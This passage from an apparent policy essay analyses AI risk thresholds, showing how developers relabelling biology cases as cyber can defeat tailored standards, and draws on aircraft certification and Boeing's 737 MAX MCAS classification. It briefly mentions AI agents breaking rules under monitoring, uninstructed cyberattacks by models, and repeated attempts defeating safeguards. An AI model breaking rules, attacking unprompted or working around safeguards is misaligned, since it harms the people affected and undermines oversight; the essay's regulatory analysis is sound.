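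Judging a biology case by the cyber threshold adds 1.805 to the expected loss, on average. The total advantage of tailoring is only 0.086, so the single threshold does better once developers relabel 0.086/1.805, or about 4.8 per cent, of biology cases as cyber. This assumes they relabel cases at random, as they might by honest mistake.

A developer trying to avoid the stricter standard would choose more carefully which cases to relabel. Relabelling changes the verdict only if p is between 1 and 20 per cent, which is true of 19 per cent of biology cases. Relabelling one of these cases adds 9.5 to the expected loss, on average. If developers relabel only such cases, the single threshold does better once they have relabelled about 0.9 per cent of all biology cases.

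Fiechter found that the banks moved an average of 3.9 per cent of their total assets, which suggests that moves on this scale are quite possible when there is something to gain. Bank assets are not AI models, however, and the banks had permission to move them. At least on these numbers, a regulator with tailored standards would need to catch nearly all deliberate relabelling.

### Applying the strictest standard to overlapping cases

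A third option is to keep tailored standards but apply the strictest one whenever a case belongs to more than one domain. Suppose a model could break into the computers of a company that makes DNA to order and turn off its customer checks. This is a cyber risk because of the method and a biology risk because of the possible consequences. Under this rule, the regulator would use the biology threshold of 1 per cent, and the developer would gain nothing by calling it a cyber risk. The Basel surcharge has a similar effect when a bank moves an asset from one rulebook to the other.

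The drawback is that the regulator will treat more harmless cyber models as dangerous. Judging a cyber case at 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent adds 0.090 to the expected loss. The advantage of tailoring is again 0.086, so this rule does better than the single threshold unless about 95 per cent of cyber cases overlap with biology. This probably understates how well the rule does, because the calculation assumes that a false negative in an overlapping case does no more harm than in any other cyber case. If the overlap is real, the harm could be as great as in biology, in which case the 1 per cent threshold would be right.

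The rule works only if the regulator can recognise an overlap. A developer could describe the attack on the DNA company as an ordinary network intrusion and leave out what the company makes. One biology case missed this way adds as much expected loss as 20 cyber cases judged too strictly. If a fifth of cyber cases overlap and the regulator handles those correctly, the rule still does worse than the single threshold once another 3.8 per cent of biology cases go unrecognised. That figure falls to 0.7 per cent if developers hide only the cases where hiding changes the verdict.

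A presumptive list like the Basel Committee's would help. Unless the developer showed otherwise, the regulator could presume that any attack on a laboratory or a DNA supplier belongs to both the cyber and biology domains, and that any attack nobody instructed belongs to both cyber and loss of control. The list would be much shorter than a complete set of definitions, and the regulator could add to it as new kinds of overlap appeared.

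The strictest standard may not always be obvious. For example, biology could have a lower threshold while cyber requires more outside testing. The regulator could then apply the stricter requirement on each point, but a developer whose case falls under both domains might have to do more than either normally requires.

### What the result depends on

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. The first two columns of figures give the share of biology cases that developers can relabel before the single threshold does better than tailored ones. The last column gives the share of cyber cases that can overlap before the single threshold does better than the strictest-standard rule.

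| Assumption | Relabelled at random | Relabelled only where the verdict changes | Overlapping cyber cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4.8% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Ten cyber cases for every biology case | 33% | 6.3% | 67% |
| All probabilities between 0 and 20% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Single threshold of 10% instead of 1.9% | 24% | 4.5% | No limit |

The number of cases in each domain matters most. If there are ten cyber cases for every biology case, the best single threshold is about 7 per cent, a compromise that suits cyber better and clears too many dangerous biology models. Tailored thresholds can then still do better than a single one even when many cases are randomly relabelled. Making both kinds of error ten times as harmful in cyber would have the same effect, so the result also depends on assuming that a false positive does equal harm in the two domains.

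The spread of probabilities matters less for honest mistakes than for deliberate relabelling. If every model's probability of danger is below 20 per cent, which may be more realistic, a move would change the verdict in most biology cases. A developer who picks cases carefully then has little advantage over one who picks at random.

The comparison also assumes that the regulator finds the best single threshold, 1.9 per cent. Cyber developers would have good reason to argue for a higher one, since 1.9 per cent would restrict many models that the tailored standard would clear. If they persuaded the regulator to choose 10 per cent, the loss would rise from 0.981 to 1.325, mostly because the regulator would then clear dangerous biology models.

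All these results require reliable estimates of p, especially near the low threshold in biology. The calculation also covers only moves between domains. If a developer drops a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion, no threshold applies to it under any of the three rules.

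## Aircraft certification: proof graded by severity, and the 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators use a single published scale that requires more proof of safety from a manufacturer when a failure would cause more harm. An engine fault and a software fault that would do equal harm belong to the same class, so the manufacturer gains nothing by describing one as the other. This makes the scale a stronger alternative to a uniform standard than separate rulebooks for each domain, such as the two that banks exploited.

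### Five classes of failure

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer sorts possible failures into five classes by how severe their effects would be. Each class except the mildest has a maximum acceptable probability, averaged per hour of flight. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, assigns a level of assurance to each class, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the number of objectives each level sets for how engineers specify, write and test the software.

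| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 5 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
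| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |

According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, "with independence" means that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it. Level A, the most severe, has only two more objectives than level B but 12 more that require a second person, so the extra severity mostly changes who does the checking.

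The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from. If society accepts one accident caused by system failures in every 10 million flight hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause one, each failure may occur at most once in a billion hours. A manufacturer can't demonstrate that rate by flying, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without the failure, or one aircraft flying constantly for some 340,000 years. It has to combine the failure rates of separate parts instead.

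The probability limits are harm thresholds, which a uniform standard of evidence could also use. The scheme counts as tailored because the evidence rules also change with the severity class. For a major failure, a manufacturer can often rely on engineers' judgement or on the good record of a similar system. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the FAA normally expects a detailed analysis that includes numbers, though it generally considers numbers alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof in every class. Like the EU Code, the scheme specifies no confidence level, and the FAA asks only for "convincing evidence" that a catastrophic failure will not occur.

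### From hazard to evidence

Suppose a manufacturer is designing the system that shows pilots their airspeed. Its engineers and pilots first list the ways it could fail. They might class a blank screen on one side as a major failure, because the other pilot can still read the speed. They would class a wrong speed that nobody notices as catastrophic, because it could lead the crew to stall the aircraft.

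No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so the engineers add a monitor that compares two sensors and warns the crew if the readings disagree. Now a catastrophe requires both a wrong reading and a broken monitor. If a wrong reading occurs once in a million hours, and the monitor has an undetected fault a thousandth of the time, the combined probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA uses the same numbers in an example. The manufacturer must also explain why it could not practically eliminate the hidden fault, and show that a shared cause, such as a loss of power, would not disable the sensor and the monitor together.

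Software whose errors could cause a catastrophe has to meet all 71 objectives of level A. A failure of the cabin entertainment system only inconveniences passengers, so the manufacturer needs to show little more than that the system cannot interfere with anything important.

### One scale for many regulators

This counts against the legibility argument, because regulators in many countries can read these files even though the evidence differs between classes. In Europe, under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a company that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level. An American and a European official who both read "level B" therefore know which objectives the company had to meet.

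After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the European Union, to review how it had certified the aircraft. This review was the best test of whether a common severity scale makes a safety file legible to outsiders. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) objects in detail to Boeing's classifications and calculations. Experts trained under ten systems of regulation could agree on what those classifications ought to have meant. But they also found the safety analyses so scattered across documents that it was hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. A common scale makes a file readable only if the company also describes each function in one place.

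Agreement also took a long time. The FAA asked an advisory committee to review its rule on system failures alongside the European one, and a working group made recommendations in 2001. The FAA did not replace its 1988 guidance, which JATR's experts described as "geriatric", until 2024.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved a surface on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS used a reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. After a similar failure in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight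 crashed and killed 157 people.

Boeing had worked under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, the 1988 guidance, which already called for severe failures to be less probable than mild ones. It put different MCAS failures in different classes:

| Failure | Boeing's class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS stops working | Minor | Boeing could accept one failure in 1,000 hours without a numerical analysis |
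| MCAS activates by mistake in normal flight | Major | Boeing could accept about one failure in 100,000 hours |
| An MCAS failure in less usual flight conditions | Hazardous | The limit was one in 10 million hours, but Boeing allowed for the small chance of being in those conditions |

Boeing put that chance at one in 1,000. MCAS could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit for a hazardous failure (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). That is ten times as often as the limit allows for a major failure in normal flight, although the same parts might have to meet both limits. JATR's experts objected that this use of the one-in-1,000 figure was not standard practice, and that the figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

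Boeing's most important classification was "major" for a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight. Under the current rule, a "catastrophic" classification would have forbidden a design in which one bad sensor could cause the failure. JATR found that MCAS had no comparison between sensors and no limit on its power that would have kept the effects of a failure within that class. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) later faulted MCAS for its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the tail.

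The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines Boeing's reasons for choosing "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the unwanted movement and correct it. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The simulator pilots therefore did not experience the shaking control column or the warnings of conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the crews of both lost aircraft faced. Those crews did not react as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

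Boeing had considered repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because it expected the crew to fully undo each one. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the classification. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after the change.

The simulator tests left out factors that would have made the failure look more serious, and their results then justified requiring less evidence about MCAS. The scale set a standard of proof for each severity class but almost none for deciding which class a failure belonged to. Even in the 2024 guidance, the FAA describes classification as "necessarily qualitative".

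### Mistake or incentive?

Much of this could have been an honest mistake. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, though JATR's experts could find no studies to support that guidance. Manufacturers took it to mean that a pilot would respond within four seconds, in which time MCAS would move the tail surface by only about one degree. It was also not absurd to assume that a crew could recover, since a crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft had recovered the day before the crash, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

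But Boeing had evidence against its assumption about timing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the rules did not require it to. The test showed that the severity class depended on a few seconds of human reaction time. Since one slow response does not show how most pilots would react, Boeing should have tested many more before relying on them to react quickly enough.

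Boeing also had a motive to play MCAS down. The committee's staff cite a 2013 email about an internal meeting on a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function called speed trim, to avoid stricter certification requirements and an impact on pilot training. A Boeing employee who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan, which was reclassification in the strict sense. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and were openly critical of Boeing, but the email is better evidence of intent than anything available about OpenAI's removal of persuasion.

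However, the email is about what Boeing called the function, and it doesn't show that Boeing chose the label "major" to save itself work. The engineers who chose the label may have believed it was right. JATR found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, which could have discouraged them from questioning the label, whether or not the engineers who chose it believed it. The FAA was also badly placed to question it, because the 45 people in its Boeing office oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500. The FAA had delegated much of the work on MCAS to that unit, and JATR's experts believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

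### The dispute moves to the label

Under a graded scale, a company that wants to do less work can argue either that its evidence is good enough or that the failure is less severe. The second argument can save a lot of work, because reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major makes the acceptable failure rate 10,000 times as high. It is also harder to check, since it often depends on how people will behave in an emergency. The Basel surcharge removes the reward for moving a bond, but no comparable rule removes a manufacturer's reward for lowering a severity label.

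A uniform standard of evidence would not remove the dispute over whether a mistaken activation was major or catastrophic, but Boeing would have needed equally good evidence for either answer. A regulator could add this requirement to a graded scale by applying one demanding standard to the choice of severity class and letting the result determine how much further work is required. Meeting that standard would take little work for an entertainment system, whose failure is obviously harmless, and much more for a function that is safe only if pilots react in time.

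JATR's experts similarly recommended that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's actions, to see whether it could be catastrophic. They also wanted manufacturers to justify the reaction times they assume, taking account of everything else happening in the cockpit. The 2024 guidance partly follows these recommendations. Manufacturers should now check that crews will recognise a warning, and should consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. If the warnings seem recognisable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

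Experience in service can also expose a wrong severity label, but only after people have died. According to FlightGlobal, an FAA analysis after the first crash concluded that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes if it was not corrected. A catastrophic failure is not supposed to happen even once in the combined service life of all aircraft of a type. The FAA had already issued instructions to pilots, but it did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash.

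### Could regulators grade AI risks this way?

Aviation regulators rely on agreed classes of harm and on decades of data about how often parts fail. The main AI risk domains have much less of either:

| Domain | Agreed severity classes | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Partly: damage is countable, and companies have tiers, but each writes its own | Partly: testers can count successful simulated attacks, but not how often criminals would succeed |
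| Biology | Partly: deaths provide a natural scale, and companies have tiers | Hardly any: laboratory trials are few, and real attacks are very rare |
| Loss of control | Barely: OpenAI has tiers but calls most of them exploratory | Only for lesser incidents, such as agents breaking rules under monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | None: OpenAI and Microsoft have published no tiers | None for severe harm: experiments measure changes in individuals' beliefs and choices |

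Cyber is the AI risk domain closest to aircraft certification, but its failure rates mean something different because an attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, can keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can also understate the chance that both fail, because the same trick may defeat both.

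An AI regulator would also need to extend the aviation classes. Two deaths are enough to make a failure catastrophic, and the limit is the same for an aircraft with 20 seats as for one with 500. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and OpenAI's of thousands are both far higher, so nearly every AI risk that these rules cover would fall in the top class, with the same limit and the same software objectives. For the worst failures, aviation's scale is therefore close to the uniform standard it is supposed to be an alternative to. The regulator could add classes for thousands or millions of deaths, consistent with the formula for t, but aviation regulators have no experience of telling such classes apart.

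Other parts of the scheme would be easier to borrow, because they do not depend on failure rates. Complex software cannot be tested exhaustively, so the FAA requires companies to develop and check it more carefully when a failure would be more severe. An AI regulator could similarly require more outside testers, or more attempts to bypass safeguards, as the possible harm increased. The proposed assurance levels for AI audits could form part of such a scale. DO-178C's objectives would not transfer well, since many require engineers to trace code back to written requirements, and a trained model has no such code for most of what it does.

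The FAA sometimes does without a probability estimate when nobody can make one. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the general rule on failures because evacuations differ too much for anyone to calculate the odds, and it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Regulators could treat manipulation the same way, requiring specific safeguards until somebody develops a usable measure.

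Like Boeing, AI developers could lower a severity rating by assuming that people will respond in time. OpenAI already makes a similar assumption about persuasion when it prefers monitoring to testing before release. JATR's experts pointed out that a test pilot who knows which fault is coming is in a very different position from an airline pilot on a routine flight. If a developer rates an uninstructed cyberattack by its model as less severe because staff would shut the model down, it should have to test that claim on staff who are not expecting an attack.
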